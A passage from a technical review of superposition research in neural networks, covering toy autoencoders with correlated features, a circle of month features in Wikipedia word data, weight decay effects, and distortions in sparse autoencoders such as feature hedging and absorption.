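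The listed default settings are β = 5 and b = −2. If we ignore the noise, the chosen month appears with a probability of 95 percent, each adjacent month with 91 percent, and each month two steps away with 62 percent. The probability falls to 12 percent at three steps and to about 1 percent or less beyond that. So February is present in about 71 percent of the samples that contain January, and July in 1.5 percent.

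Under these settings, the two components that describe position on the circle together account for about 65 percent of the variance. The next two together account for about 12 percent, and the remaining eight account for about 3 percent each. The circle therefore stands out, although the data do not lie entirely in two dimensions.

The default settings also make the data much denser than real text, with each feature present in about 36 percent of samples, although Prieto and colleagues describe the recipe as retaining the extreme sparsity of word data. In the earlier experiments on correlated pairs, all three pairs merged at that density.

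They trained networks with 2 to 12 dimensions, with and without a ReLU. The linear networks did PCA, as theory requires. Those with two dimensions spread the twelve features around a circle in the right order, and those with more dimensions added weaker components to the circle.

The ReLU networks learned the same circular pattern when the bottleneck was small, with positive inner products between neighbouring months and negative ones between months on opposite sides of the year. Prieto and colleagues say the circular pattern holds at all sizes below six dimensions, though they also say that the ReLU and linear matrices resemble each other at two and three dimensions and diverge at larger sizes. From six to ten dimensions, the ReLU networks learned opposed pairs instead.

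The switch makes sense at six dimensions because twelve features form six opposed pairs, and each pair takes one dimension. If each month is paired with the one six steps away, a pair fails only when both its months are present, which happens in about 0.5 percent of samples. By a rough calculation, the total squared error is then about 0.06 per sample, compared with 0.47 for PCA in six dimensions.

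Pairs lose most of their advantage over PCA at five dimensions, because only five pairs fit and the network has to output the average for the two remaining features. This raises the error to about 0.51, compared with 0.56 for PCA. Adding a ReLU to PCA's output can only lower its error, because no true value is negative.

January can point away from July in both arrangements, but on the circle it also overlaps with February, and each contributes to the other's reconstruction. In six perpendicular pairs, January and February are at right angles, so the network reconstructs each one without any contribution from the other, even though they occur together just as often.

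At twelve dimensions, the networks gave every feature its own perpendicular direction and reconstructed the data almost perfectly. The circle no longer appeared in the weights, but it would still appear in the middle layer's activations. Twelve perpendicular directions of length 1 only rotate the data, so PCA on the activations would recover the same circle as PCA on the inputs. A researcher who examines feature directions could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same network than one who examines activations.

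Prieto and colleagues also tried a figure-of-eight and a sphere. For the figure-of-eight, they replaced the point on the circle with (sin θ, sin 2θ). A feature at the crossing then has a direction of zero length, so it appears at random, regardless of the other features. For the sphere, they drew points evenly from its surface and spread the features roughly evenly over it.

The results resembled those for the ring. The Gram matrices of the linear and ReLU networks were similar at two and three dimensions. At larger sizes, such as eight dimensions, each feature in the ReLU networks overlapped with only a few others, which is typical of interference filtering. The switch therefore also occurs with shapes other than circles. Under a tight bottleneck, the ReLU network takes on whatever strong low-dimensional shape the correlations have.

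### Do different training runs give the same geometry?

If the correlations determine the geometry, networks that start from different random weights should end up with the same arrangement. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this with small classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They mainly studied adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed by a small amount to make a classifier give the wrong answer, but they also measured how the geometry varied between runs.

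Each network receives evidence for a set of classes, compresses it linearly into fewer dimensions, and must identify the class with the most evidence. Unlike the compressing autoencoder, it has separate matrices for compressing and reading out, and it is not trained to reproduce its input.

Stevinson and colleagues used three kinds of data. In the uncorrelated data, each input is active or inactive independently of the others. In the paired data, each input for one class switches on together with an input for a partner class. In the global data, the program draws a random angle φ for each sample and makes the inputs for class k active with probability

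pₖ = p_base + A cos(φ + 2πk/K)

where K is the number of classes, p_base is the average probability and A is the size of the swing. Classes with neighbouring numbers therefore tend to be active together, as in the ring of months.

They trained ten networks for each condition. For each network, they listed the cosines between all pairs of class directions, then computed how strongly these lists correlated between networks. A correlation of 1 means that the same classes have the same relative angles in both networks, up to a common scale.

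| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 in 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 in 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The averages come from 45 comparisons among ten networks. Each network appears in nine of them, so the comparisons aren't independent and the reported significance tests look stronger than they are. But the gap between global and uncorrelated data is far larger than the spread within either condition, so the main result doesn't depend on those tests.

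The pattern is also consistent with the symmetry of the data. Relabelling the classes leaves uncorrelated data unchanged, so nothing in the data favours placing any two particular classes together. Pairing the classes fixes the relation between partners but not between pairs, as with the hexagon. Correlations around a ring relate every class to every other.

A geometry can be repeatable without placing related features close together. In the paired data, Stevinson and colleagues found partners at right angles, and they attribute their results to features that are active at the same time taking positions that limit interference. This is the opposite of constructive interference, but the task also differs. A classifier has to identify which of two partners has more evidence, and overlap makes that harder, while an autoencoder that is short of dimensions can lower its error by letting them overlap.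 The geometry evidently depends on the task as well as on the correlations.

### An apparent conflict over weight decay

Two groups have reported seemingly contradictory effects of weight decay. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that stronger weight decay reduces superposition. Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay brings back clusters of overlapping directions in networks trained on real words. They attribute this to shared directions needing smaller weights.

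Liu and colleagues used essentially the same ReLU autoencoder, with 1,000 independent features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. In the main set-up, the second most common feature appeared half as often as the most common one, the third most common appeared a third as often, and so on. Inputs contained one feature on average.

They then varied the weight decay and counted the share of features whose directions were longer than 1/2. The exact threshold made little difference because the lengths fell into two groups, one near 0 and one near 1. With strong decay, the number of features above the threshold was of the same order as the number of dimensions, and these were mostly the frequent ones. With the weakest decay, nearly all 1,000 features were above it. The result held whether they made the frequencies more unequal or less.

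The weight decay setting, γ, runs from −1 to 1. Positive values give ordinary weight decay, while negative values make each training step pull every feature's direction towards length 1, lengthening the short ones and shortening the long ones. A network trained at γ = −1 therefore represents nearly all the features partly because the training rule favours unit-length directions for every feature. Only results from settings of zero and above are evidence about the effects of ordinary weight decay.

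In the networks trained with negative settings, roughly m²/2 features had directions longer than 1, or about 800 in a network with 40 dimensions. These directions were spread apart, with an average squared overlap close to 1/m, about the smallest value that geometry allows for so many vectors. Liu and colleagues also found that networks with more superposition had lower errors at the same number of dimensions. This superposition is the interference-filtering kind, the only kind that helps when features are independent.

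Correlated features can remain as a group under weight decay, even if the penalty would drop each one on its own. Their directions are then short and overlap, as with the ten rare words in the linear network.

The two groups also measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted long directions, whereas Prieto and colleagues used two-dimensional maps of the words to study how the directions were arranged. They built these maps from cosines, which depend on the angle between two directions but not on their lengths. A word whose direction has length 0.2 therefore appears on the map as clearly as one whose direction has length 1, but it would not count as represented under a threshold of 1/2.

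The ring of twelve features shows how far the two measures can diverge. In the two-dimensional PCA solution, each feature has a squared length of 1/6, or a length of about 0.41. None of the features passes the threshold, even though they lie in order around a circle.

Both findings can be true, since weight decay can reduce the number of features with long directions while making the remaining structure follow the correlations more closely. Stevinson and colleagues report a related effect in image classifiers trained on ten categories of small photographs. When they raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of principal components needed to account for 95 percent of the variance fell from 29 to 6, in a layer with 384 dimensions. Weight decay had in effect narrowed the bottleneck, and the ring experiment produced circles when the bottleneck was narrow.

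This explanation still needs a direct test. Liu and colleagues drew all their features independently, and Prieto and colleagues do not report how many of their word directions exceed a given length. One could settle the question by training networks on correlated data at several strengths of ordinary weight decay and recording the lengths and angles.

It is also unclear how far either result applies to language models. Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to suppress superposition in these models and suggest training methods that encourage it instead. But the language models they examined had strong superposition without needing a special pull towards unit length. They suggest that the different loss function may be responsible.

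### What has to come from real text

Prieto and colleagues built the circle of months into their data. Their experiment shows that a ReLU network with a tight bottleneck preserves the circle, and that the network drops it from the weights when there is enough room for opposed pairs. The experiment cannot show that the words for months in ordinary text are correlated in this way, or that those correlations are strong enough to matter.

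The switch at six dimensions doesn't carry over directly to a large vocabulary either. The twelve invented months use the whole middle layer. In a network that stores thousands of words, the months share limited space with all the others, and nobody sets the number of dimensions they receive. The same network could therefore be past the switch for common words but not for rare ones.

Invented months are also equally frequent, and their correlations depend only on how far apart they are in the year. Real months differ in frequency, and some are closely tied to words outside the group, as December is to Christmas. In the pentagon experiment, one rarer feature was enough to break the shape, so results for identical features may not apply unchanged to real months.

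## Experiments on words from real text

Prieto and colleagues trained the same ReLU autoencoder on passages from Wikipedia to test whether words in ordinary text are correlated in the same way as the ring of invented months, and strongly enough to shape a network. They call the set-up Bag-of-Words Superposition, after the "bag of words", which records the words in a passage but not their order.

Each feature is the presence of one word, so the researchers know every feature of every input, as they do with synthetic data, but the correlations between features come from real text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, each with its own tendency to occur together or apart, and many belong to larger topics such as football or chemistry.

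### From text to zeros and ones

The experiments use WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. Prieto and colleagues split it into records, each a line or a paragraph, and listed the 10,000 most frequent words after removing prepositions and very common words such as "the". They turned each record into a list of 10,000 numbers, with a 1 for each listed word that occurs in the record and a 0 for each one that doesn't. They then merged each run of 20 consecutive records into one sample, in which a word has the value 1 if it occurs in any of the 20.

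A passage that mentions January five times now has the same representation as one that mentions it once, and "March" is a single feature whether it refers to the month or to soldiers. The passages are also long, since twenty lines of WikiText-103 average about 1,100 words, so two words can count as occurring together when they are several paragraphs apart. The correlations therefore mostly reflect a passage's topic, and only slightly which words are adjacent in a sentence.

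The network is trained on 1,621,198 samples and validated, or tested, on another 180,133 held back from training. The total is close to the number of lines in the whole corpus, so a new sample must begin at almost every line and share 19 of its 20 records with the next. Prieto and colleagues don't say how they chose the validation samples. If they chose them at random, about 99 percent share 19 records with some training sample, and the validation scores come from text that the network has almost entirely seen. The overlap also means the data amount to about 90,000 separate passages rather than 1.8 million, which matters most for words that appear in only a few articles.

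### Clusters on a map of the vocabulary

To inspect the learned directions, Prieto and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. They coloured the words by category, such as verbs, proper names and sports. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the 4,000 most frequent words into these categories, and the researchers then corrected them by hand. Neither UMAP nor the autoencoder uses the categories, so any grouping by colour comes from the directions the network learned from the text.

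With 200 dimensions, or 50 words per dimension, words of the same colour form distinct clusters. The clusters also have finer structure, with words about medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology in separate areas of the science cluster. The clusters are weaker with 800 dimensions, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues trained a network of that size with a weight decay of 4. A longer series of maps shows that the clusters persist across a wider range of latent sizes with weight decay than without it. Both results fit the theory, in which a tight bottleneck and a penalty on the weights each favour shared directions.

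However, the evidence for this trend is visual, and Prieto and colleagues don't measure how clustered any of the maps is. The strength of a cluster is also hard to judge by eye because UMAP rescales distances around each point. A word whose closest neighbour is 85 degrees away can appear as near to it on the map as one whose closest neighbour is 30 degrees away. Prieto and colleagues also found the clusters with two other algorithms, t-SNE and PaCMAP, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of UMAP. But those algorithms are also designed to preserve neighbourhoods and don't show the size of the overlaps any better.

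Two measurements at each latent size and weight decay could help check the claim that clusters fade and return. The first would be the share of each word's 15 nearest directions that belong to its category, compared with the share after shuffling the categories. The second would be the average cosine between words of the same category, which would show the size of the overlap.

The weight decay was also strong. Prieto and colleagues don't name the optimizer for the word autoencoders, but if it was AdamW, a setting of 4 at their starting learning rate of 0.001 removes 0.4 percent of every weight at each step. Language model developers usually choose settings near 0.1, with lower learning rates. Prieto and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why clusters appear in language models trained with weight decay. The result shows that decay can produce clusters in an autoencoder, at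 a strength that developers don't normally use for language models.

### A meaningful position without accurate recovery

The network groups words by meaning, placing "nebula" among the other astronomy words, for example, and it can do this even for words it stores poorly. Prieto and colleagues drew separate maps for the words with an R-squared above 0.3 and those below it, and the words below 0.3 also formed clusters by meaning at several latent sizes. At 200 dimensions, where the science words divide neatly into their branches, the network reconstructs many of the words in these clusters only partially.

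A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that 5 percent of passages are about astronomy, and that each of 20 astronomy words appears in a fifth of those passages, independently of the others, and nowhere else. If a linear network has only one dimension available for these words, it does best by giving them all the same direction and reconstructing each word as the average of all 20. The words then form a perfect cluster on a map drawn from angles, but the R-squared for each word is about 0.23, so the network recovers none of them.

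In this example, the network has stored roughly how much astronomy vocabulary a passage contains. Each word's position follows from the words it appears with, and learning that takes far less room than learning to tell the word apart from them. Prieto and colleagues describe the position of such a word as a best guess induced by the surrounding features. As the latent size grows, more words rise above 0.3, but they are already arranged by topic before they do.

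### The circle of months

The months form a circle in the text data before any network is involved. Prieto and colleagues ran PCA on the twelve columns of the data that record the months, and the first two components arranged the months in calendar order around a circle. They found the same circle when they ran PCA on the twelve month directions from a ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months they occur with. A third component adds a wave to the circle of months, and the days of the week also have structure beyond two dimensions.

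Each month in these inputs is a separate feature that is on or off. The inputs contain no angle, unlike the invented data, and the order comes entirely from which months share passages. Some researchers have taken ordered circles in language models as evidence that certain features occupy a plane rather than a single direction. Prieto and colleagues reply that a network can produce a circle by compressing twelve one-dimensional features, so the circle alone doesn't undermine the view that features are single directions.

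A commenter on the forum post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* objects that explanations of this kind assume what they need to explain when they specify the correlations between features, because the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the embeddings and contains everything interesting. The objection is partly right, since the autoencoder experiment traces the circle in the weights to a circle in the text but doesn't explain why the text has one. However, the experiment also shows that a network with a ReLU keeps the circle even though it could filter interference instead, which one couldn't infer from the correlations alone.

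It is less certain how much of the circle the network keeps. In the ring experiment, the ReLU network did not keep the circle when it had enough dimensions. The clusters of words were already weaker at 800 dimensions than at 200, yet the month circle comes from a network with 1,000. Weight decay could explain the difference, since it brought the clusters back at 800. But Prieto and colleagues don't mention weight decay for the month network, either with the result or in their list of training settings.

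The circle could also remain without weight decay, because PCA on only twelve directions picks up very faint order. Suppose the twelve directions have length 1, with a cosine of 0.05 between neighbouring months and 0 between all other pairs. Neighbours are then 87 degrees apart, and the months barely interfere. PCA still places them in a perfect circle, in the right order. Only the variance would show how weak the pattern is, since the first two components explain 20 percent of it, compared with 18 percent for any two components if the directions were exactly perpendicular.

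So a clear circle can appear at 1,000 dimensions even if the months are almost perpendicular to one another, and it is compatible with weak clusters at 800. The circle would then reflect correlations in the text but contribute little to the reconstruction. If the network had strong weight decay, the overlaps could be much larger and could help the reconstruction substantially. The cosines between the months, or the share of variance in the first two components, would distinguish the two cases, but Prieto and colleagues report neither.

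### The linear-decoder test

Prieto and colleagues give a second piece of evidence that the network uses the correlations between months. They trained a new decoder without a ReLU to read the months from the middle layer, and it reached an R-squared of 0.98. No two months were exactly perpendicular. The months are therefore in linear superposition by the paper's definition.

The score shows that the months can be read without a ReLU, but this would also be true of words that each have a dimension almost to themselves. The network can give about 1,000 of its 10,000 words such a dimension, and the months are plausibly among them because they are very common in an encyclopedia.

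Requiring the months to overlap excludes very little, since any twelve words in the network would meet the condition. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of around ±0.03, and the cosine is almost never exactly zero.

The paper is also unclear about what the decoder received. The appendix describes decoders trained on the whole middle layer, where thousands of other words can interfere with the months, but the formula for the month result includes only the months' own weights. If the decoder received only the months' contributions, almost any twelve directions in 1,000 dimensions would allow a score near 1, because a linear decoder can exactly undo the overlap between them.

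The test would be more informative with a control group. One could train the same decoder on twelve words that are as frequent as the months but come from unrelated topics. If they also score 0.98, the months' score is not evidence of calendar structure. One could also measure the squared length of each month's direction, which would be close to 1 if the month had its own dimension and much smaller if the decoder relied on the other months to represent it.

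### Christmas, the Beatles and air pressure

Better evidence for constructive interference comes from a word-by-word comparison by Prieto and colleagues. They measured how well the network reconstructed a word when it was the only word in the input, and then how well it reconstructed the same word in real passages. If interference were only harmful, the network would reconstruct the word best when it appeared alone.

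"Christmas" on its own comes out at 0.2 instead of the correct value of 1. In 81 percent of the validation passages that contain the word, the other words, including "December" and "Day", bring its value closer to 1. A passage that lists all twelve months, such as a table of monthly temperatures, doesn't produce a false reading for "Christmas". The word points towards December and away from the summer months, so the months' contributions nearly cancel out.

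The network uses a negative bias and the ReLU to keep the output for "Christmas" at 0 in passages that contain "December" and "Day" but not "Christmas". The bias also lowers the output when "Christmas" appears without the words that usually accompany it. Suppose that the squared length of the Christmas direction is 0.6, the bias is −0.4, and the accompanying words add a total of 0.4. (These values are invented, but they reproduce the reading of 0.2.) The output for "Christmas" is then 0.6 when it appears with those words, 0 when they appear without it, and 0.2 when it appears in a passage on an unrelated subject.

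Context matters even more for the words connected with the Beatles. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to have nearly private dimensions, and their R-squared is close to zero when they appear alone but above 0.5 on real validation passages. For "Beatles", as for "Christmas", context improves the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages that contain the word.

The 81 percent is weaker evidence than the R-squared. If a word's reading on its own is near 0, context can hardly lower it, because the ReLU keeps it from going below 0, and even a slight rise counts as an improvement. The percentage also leaves out passages without the word, where context could make the reading worse. R-squared covers both kinds of passage, so if a network output "Beatles" whenever "Lennon" appeared, each mistake would lower its score. For such rare words, though, the R-squared may be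 inflated if overlapping passages from the same few articles ended up in both the training and validation data.

The most extreme case is "mbar" (millibar), where context helps in every validation passage that contains the word. The words that help are "barometric" and "inHg" (inches of mercury, another unit of air pressure). It makes sense for a network to save room here, since a passage that gives a pressure in one unit often gives it in the other. But the network can't reconstruct "mbar" in a passage that lacks the words that usually accompany it.

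These examples support the central claim of Prieto and colleagues better than the circle does, because they measure what the overlap contributes. But they cover only a few words, which the researchers picked. The share of words in the vocabulary that come out better in context than alone would indicate how typical these examples are.

### Common words and rare words

The most complete count of the vocabulary comes from a test on a network with 800 dimensions. Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if it reached a threshold of 0.5. (They write R, but presumably mean R-squared.) A linear decoder recovers 522 words, the most frequent ones. Another 4,073 are in non-linear superposition, meaning that recovering them requires a decoder with a ReLU. The remaining 5,405 words, more than half of the vocabulary, are in neither group.

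The threshold is generous, since a rare word passes with an output of 0.3 wherever it occurs and 0 everywhere else. A stricter threshold would reduce the total number of words in the two groups, and it could move words from the linear group to the non-linear one. Both counts might be very different at the tolerance implied by the months' score of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues report the split at only one threshold.

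The size of the linear group doesn't require any use of correlations either. A network with 800 dimensions could give each of the 522 words its own dimension and have 278 left for all the others. These words are the most frequent, which fits this explanation because a network with limited space gains most from storing frequent words accurately. But their frequency doesn't prove the explanation, since frequent words can have correlations too. The network must use a more sophisticated method for the larger group, because 4,073 words cannot all have their own dimensions.

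Words labeled "non-linear" can still gain from correlations. "Beatles", for example, scores well only when the ReLU suppresses false readings and the words it occurs with also contribute.

It also isn't clear which network the counts describe. The paper refers to the 800-dimensional network in a figure, but that figure shows two, one trained without weight decay and one with weight decay set to 4. If weight decay favours linear superposition, as Prieto and colleagues argue, the linear group should be larger in the network trained with it. Counting the groups in both networks would test the argument directly, without relying on anyone's impression of a map.

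They followed two groups of words more closely as the latent size grew, the twelve months and the first ten Roman numerals. In small networks both groups are in order. In larger ones the months become perpendicular first, while the numerals still form an ordered pattern. Months are more common, so errors on them cost more, and it pays to give them separate dimensions sooner. (A caption in the appendix gives the opposite order and has the months keeping their structure for longer, but the main text and the plots it describes agree that the months lose it first.)

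To measure how much the directions of a group of words overlap, Prieto and colleagues squared all the inner products between them, added them up and took the square root. Zero means every pair is perpendicular. But inner products depend on length as well as angle, and rare words tend to have short directions. Ten numerals of length 0.2 that all point exactly the same way would score 0.38, while twelve months of length 1 that are about 87 degrees apart would score 0.57. The measure can therefore rank a group of nearly separate words above one whose members share a single direction, so comparing the two curves requires caution. The plots of the numerals in order don't have this problem, and they support the conclusion that different words in the same network can be at different stages.

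### Longer passages

If correlations drive the geometry, changing them should change the solution. Prieto and colleagues varied the number of records merged into each sample. When merging more records made the passages longer, fewer principal components accounted for 95 percent of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU network's output. They scored the decoder against the network's output rather than the true words. A score of 1 means the decoder reproduces the output perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always returning the network's average output.

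They attribute the result to the shared structure in longer passages, which makes patterns of co-occurrence denser and more informative. But longer passages also contain more of the listed words, and this alone could produce the same result. A word that occurs in 1 percent of lines, independently from line to line, occurs in 18 percent of 20-line blocks. In the experiments on correlated pairs, denser data alone was enough to push the networks towards PCA.

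One could separate the two causes by merging 20 records drawn at random from different articles. These samples would contain at least as many different words on average, but would lose most of the shared topics. If the linear decoder did just as well on them, density would be the better explanation.

### Another collection of text and another network

Prieto and colleagues repeated the experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, again with 10,000 words. They merged 10 records into each sample, with no overlap between samples. The directions again formed clusters by meaning, and PCA found a circle in both the data and the weights. The clusters and the circle therefore don't depend on Wikipedia's style or on repeated text. The paper describes the words in the circle as months of the year in the text but as days of the week in the caption.

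The other replication replaces the autoencoder with a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its input is text from WikiText-103, in stretches of up to 512 words. It has a vocabulary of 16,000 words and represents each word with 768 numbers. Its task at every position is to output which words have appeared so far. Prieto and colleagues call it a two-layer transformer, although their description lists one block, with an attention step and a feed-forward step. Its word embeddings formed clusters, and PCA on its output weights placed the months in order around a circle.

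This transformer differs from the autoencoder in architecture and in its loss function, which scores a yes-or-no prediction for each word instead of using squared error. Its weight decay was only 0.05, so the circle doesn't require a setting as extreme as 4. But its task is close to the autoencoder's, because it keeps a record of the words it has already seen instead of predicting the next word as a language model does. The result makes it more plausible that compressing a list of words leads to this geometry in different kinds of networks, but it isn't evidence about the effects of training on next-word prediction.

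Both the autoencoder and the transformer also tie their weights, and Prieto and colleagues name untied autoencoders as a next step. With tied weights, any two words contribute equally to each other's outputs. If "December" adds 0.3 to "Christmas", then "Christmas" adds 0.3 to "December". The text is less symmetrical, since a passage about Christmas is probably more likely to mention December than a passage that mentions December is to be about Christmas. A network with separate matrices could set the two contributions independently. It could even write words in well-separated directions and use their correlations only in the decoder, so the circles and clusters might be weaker in one matrix than in the other. The proof that rules this out for penalized linear networks doesn't cover networks with a ReLU.

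## Sparse autoencoders with too few latents

Prieto and colleagues could read each word's direction from their autoencoder's weights. For a language model, researchers have to estimate the feature directions, and one way is to train an SAE on the model's activations. If the SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, it can merge features that tend to occur together, much as PCA does in a compressing autoencoder.

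### The equations

Let a be an activation, a list of numbers from one layer of the model. An SAE computes its latents z and a reconstruction a′:

z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

a′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimizes |a − a′|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ. The second term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most latents at zero, and λ sets its strength. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. When researchers say that two latents are close together, they usually mean that their columns are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats the columns only as candidate estimates of the model's feature directions.

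Some variants do not use the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK selects the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so k is the average number kept per input. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

### One latent for two features

Suppose that a model stores two features in perpendicular directions e₁ and e₂, each of length 1. An SAE has a single latent, which is 1 when feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise. The best reconstruction in each case is the average activation for that case. Without feature 1, the average is P(f₂ | not f₁) e₂, and the decoder bias can supply it. With feature 1, the average is e₁ + P(f₂ | f₁) e₂. The latent's direction has to make up the difference:

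e₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | not f₁)] e₂

In the earlier two-feature example, each feature was present in 10 percent of inputs and both in 5 percent. Feature 2 then occurs in half of the inputs that contain feature 1 and in 5.6 percent of the others, so the latent's direction is e₁ + 0.44 e₂. This is 24 degrees away from e₁, although the model's own two directions are perpendicular. If the features are independent, the bracket is zero and the latent points along e₁. (Without a decoder bias, the second probability drops out and even independent features mix a little.)

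Mixing in feature 2 lowers the average squared error from 0.09 to 0.072. The error can fall further if the latent also responds to feature 2. The outputs of a one-latent SAE all lie on a line, and the line that best fits the data runs along the first principal component, here e₁ + e₂. This line gives an error of 0.05, the same as the shared direction in the compressing autoencoder. So without a sparsity penalty, the best one-latent SAE does PCA. The penalty discourages this solution because a latent that responds to both features is active in 15 percent of inputs instead of 10.

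### Feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this kind of mixing and trained one-latent SAEs to demonstrate it. The data had two features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, and feature 1 was present in a quarter of inputs.

| Relation between the features | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ given not f₁) | Direction the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
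| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | Feature 1 only |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | The same with a weak penalty, feature 1 only with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

In the hierarchical case, the latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, in both the encoder and the decoder. The first principal component of these data has a ratio of feature 2 to feature 1 of 0.25, so the SAE seems to have learned something very close to PCA.

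A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only when the features were positively correlated and not in a hierarchy. In that case, responding to feature 2 makes the latent fire more often, which increases the L1 loss. In the hierarchy, feature 2 never appears without feature 1, so responding to it doesn't make the latent fire more often. A negative component of feature 2 doesn't make it fire more often either. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two latents, it recovered the features whether their correlation was positive or negative, so the mixing came from the shortage of latents as well as from the correlation.

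An SAE with enough latents may still fail to recover the true features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with nested features, covering ten of 165 planned settings. None recovered the full set of features, and none merged any. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true feature. For two nested features, merging them is known to be optimal under the exact sparse-coding objective. Calculations of the best solution, like the one for a single latent, may therefore not predict what a larger SAE learns.

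To look for hedging in two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on them and then added 64 latents to each SAE. If an original latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, a new latent for that feature should remove that part from the original latent. They trained each enlarged SAE and a copy without the new latents on the same additional text. They then measured how much of the difference between the original latents' directions in the two SAEs lies along the new latents, and subtracted the same figure for random directions.

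Hedging by this measure was much greater in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536. The narrowest SAE had 128 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers, so it was also compressing in the ordinary sense. In one case, a single added latent learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most to it responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

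Random directions are a lenient baseline. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and both the new latents and any incidental changes to the old ones probably tend to align with the high-variance directions. Some overlap would then appear even without hedging, so a small positive score in a wide SAE is weak evidence of hedging. Directions from a separately trained SAE would be a fairer baseline.

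### Absorption and a proposed remedy

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but makes a different distortion, feature absorption, more likely. A latent for cities in the United States might not fire on Detroit because a separate Detroit latent fires instead. The Detroit latent's decoder column then has to include the general direction as well as the Detroit-specific one. If those two directions are perpendicular and equally long, the column lies 45 degrees from the general latent's column.

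Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging against absorption. They started from the matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct its input from its first few latents alone, from a larger set, and so on up to the whole dictionary. This counters absorption, because the general latents in the first set must work without the specific ones. But the first set is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to a general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so they weighted each set's loss separately to make the two cancel.

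In a toy problem with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner set gave nearly perfect latents. The SAE started at the correct solution, so the result shows that training stays close to that solution, but not that it would get there from another starting point. When the specific features differed in frequency, no single weight cancelled everything.

On Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues used five nested sets, from 128 to 32,768 latents. They got the best results on several measures by giving each set about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, which leaves the smallest with a weight of 0.32. These SAEs beat both ordinary and standard matryoshka SAEs at tasks such as identifying a concept from a single latent. Higher weights on the inner sets worked better in a test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

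### Feature splitting

As an SAE grows, several narrower latents often replace a broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes this feature splitting to the pressure for sparsity.

Suppose a model represents algebra passages as e₀ + e₁ and geometry passages as e₀ + e₂, where e₀ stands for mathematics and all three directions are perpendicular. A small SAE may have room only for a mathematics latent. A larger one could keep that latent and add one each for e₁ and e₂, but every passage would then activate two latents, giving an L1 penalty of 2. If it instead has one latent along e₀ + e₁ and another along e₀ + e₂, every passage activates only one, and the penalty is 1.41. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, in which the two latents are 60 degrees apart.

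The closeness reflects something in the model, since both kinds of passage contain e₀. But the SAE's size and penalty determine whether e₀ has its own latent or appears as an overlap between two others. The same paper describes analyses in which a smaller set of "meta-latents" accounts for much of the content of an SAE's directions, as we would expect if many latents share parts.

The design of the SAE also affects how close its latents are. According to *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026), matryoshka SAEs reduce splitting and absorption, and their decoder directions are less similar by one measure. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which latents can be close without any relation between features. Variational SAEs add random noise to the latents, and at a fixed noise level their penalty reduces to the sum of the squared latents. The penalty for representing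 a component of size c is then c² with one latent, but only c²/2 if two latents with the same direction share it equally. This penalty can therefore favour duplicates, whereas an L1 penalty is c in both cases.

### What each type assumes about geometry

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that each type of encoder suits only certain arrangements of concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. In a TopK SAE the latents compete, which suits concepts that differ in angle. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions.

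They tested this on two-dimensional clusters at different distances from the origin and measured the F1 score, which is 1 when a latent fires for all of a cluster and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In a second experiment, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

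Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between the activation and a set of learned points. It scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. However, SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and they tested it only on mutually exclusive concepts, so the experiments don't show how it would handle features that occur together, such as December and Christmas.

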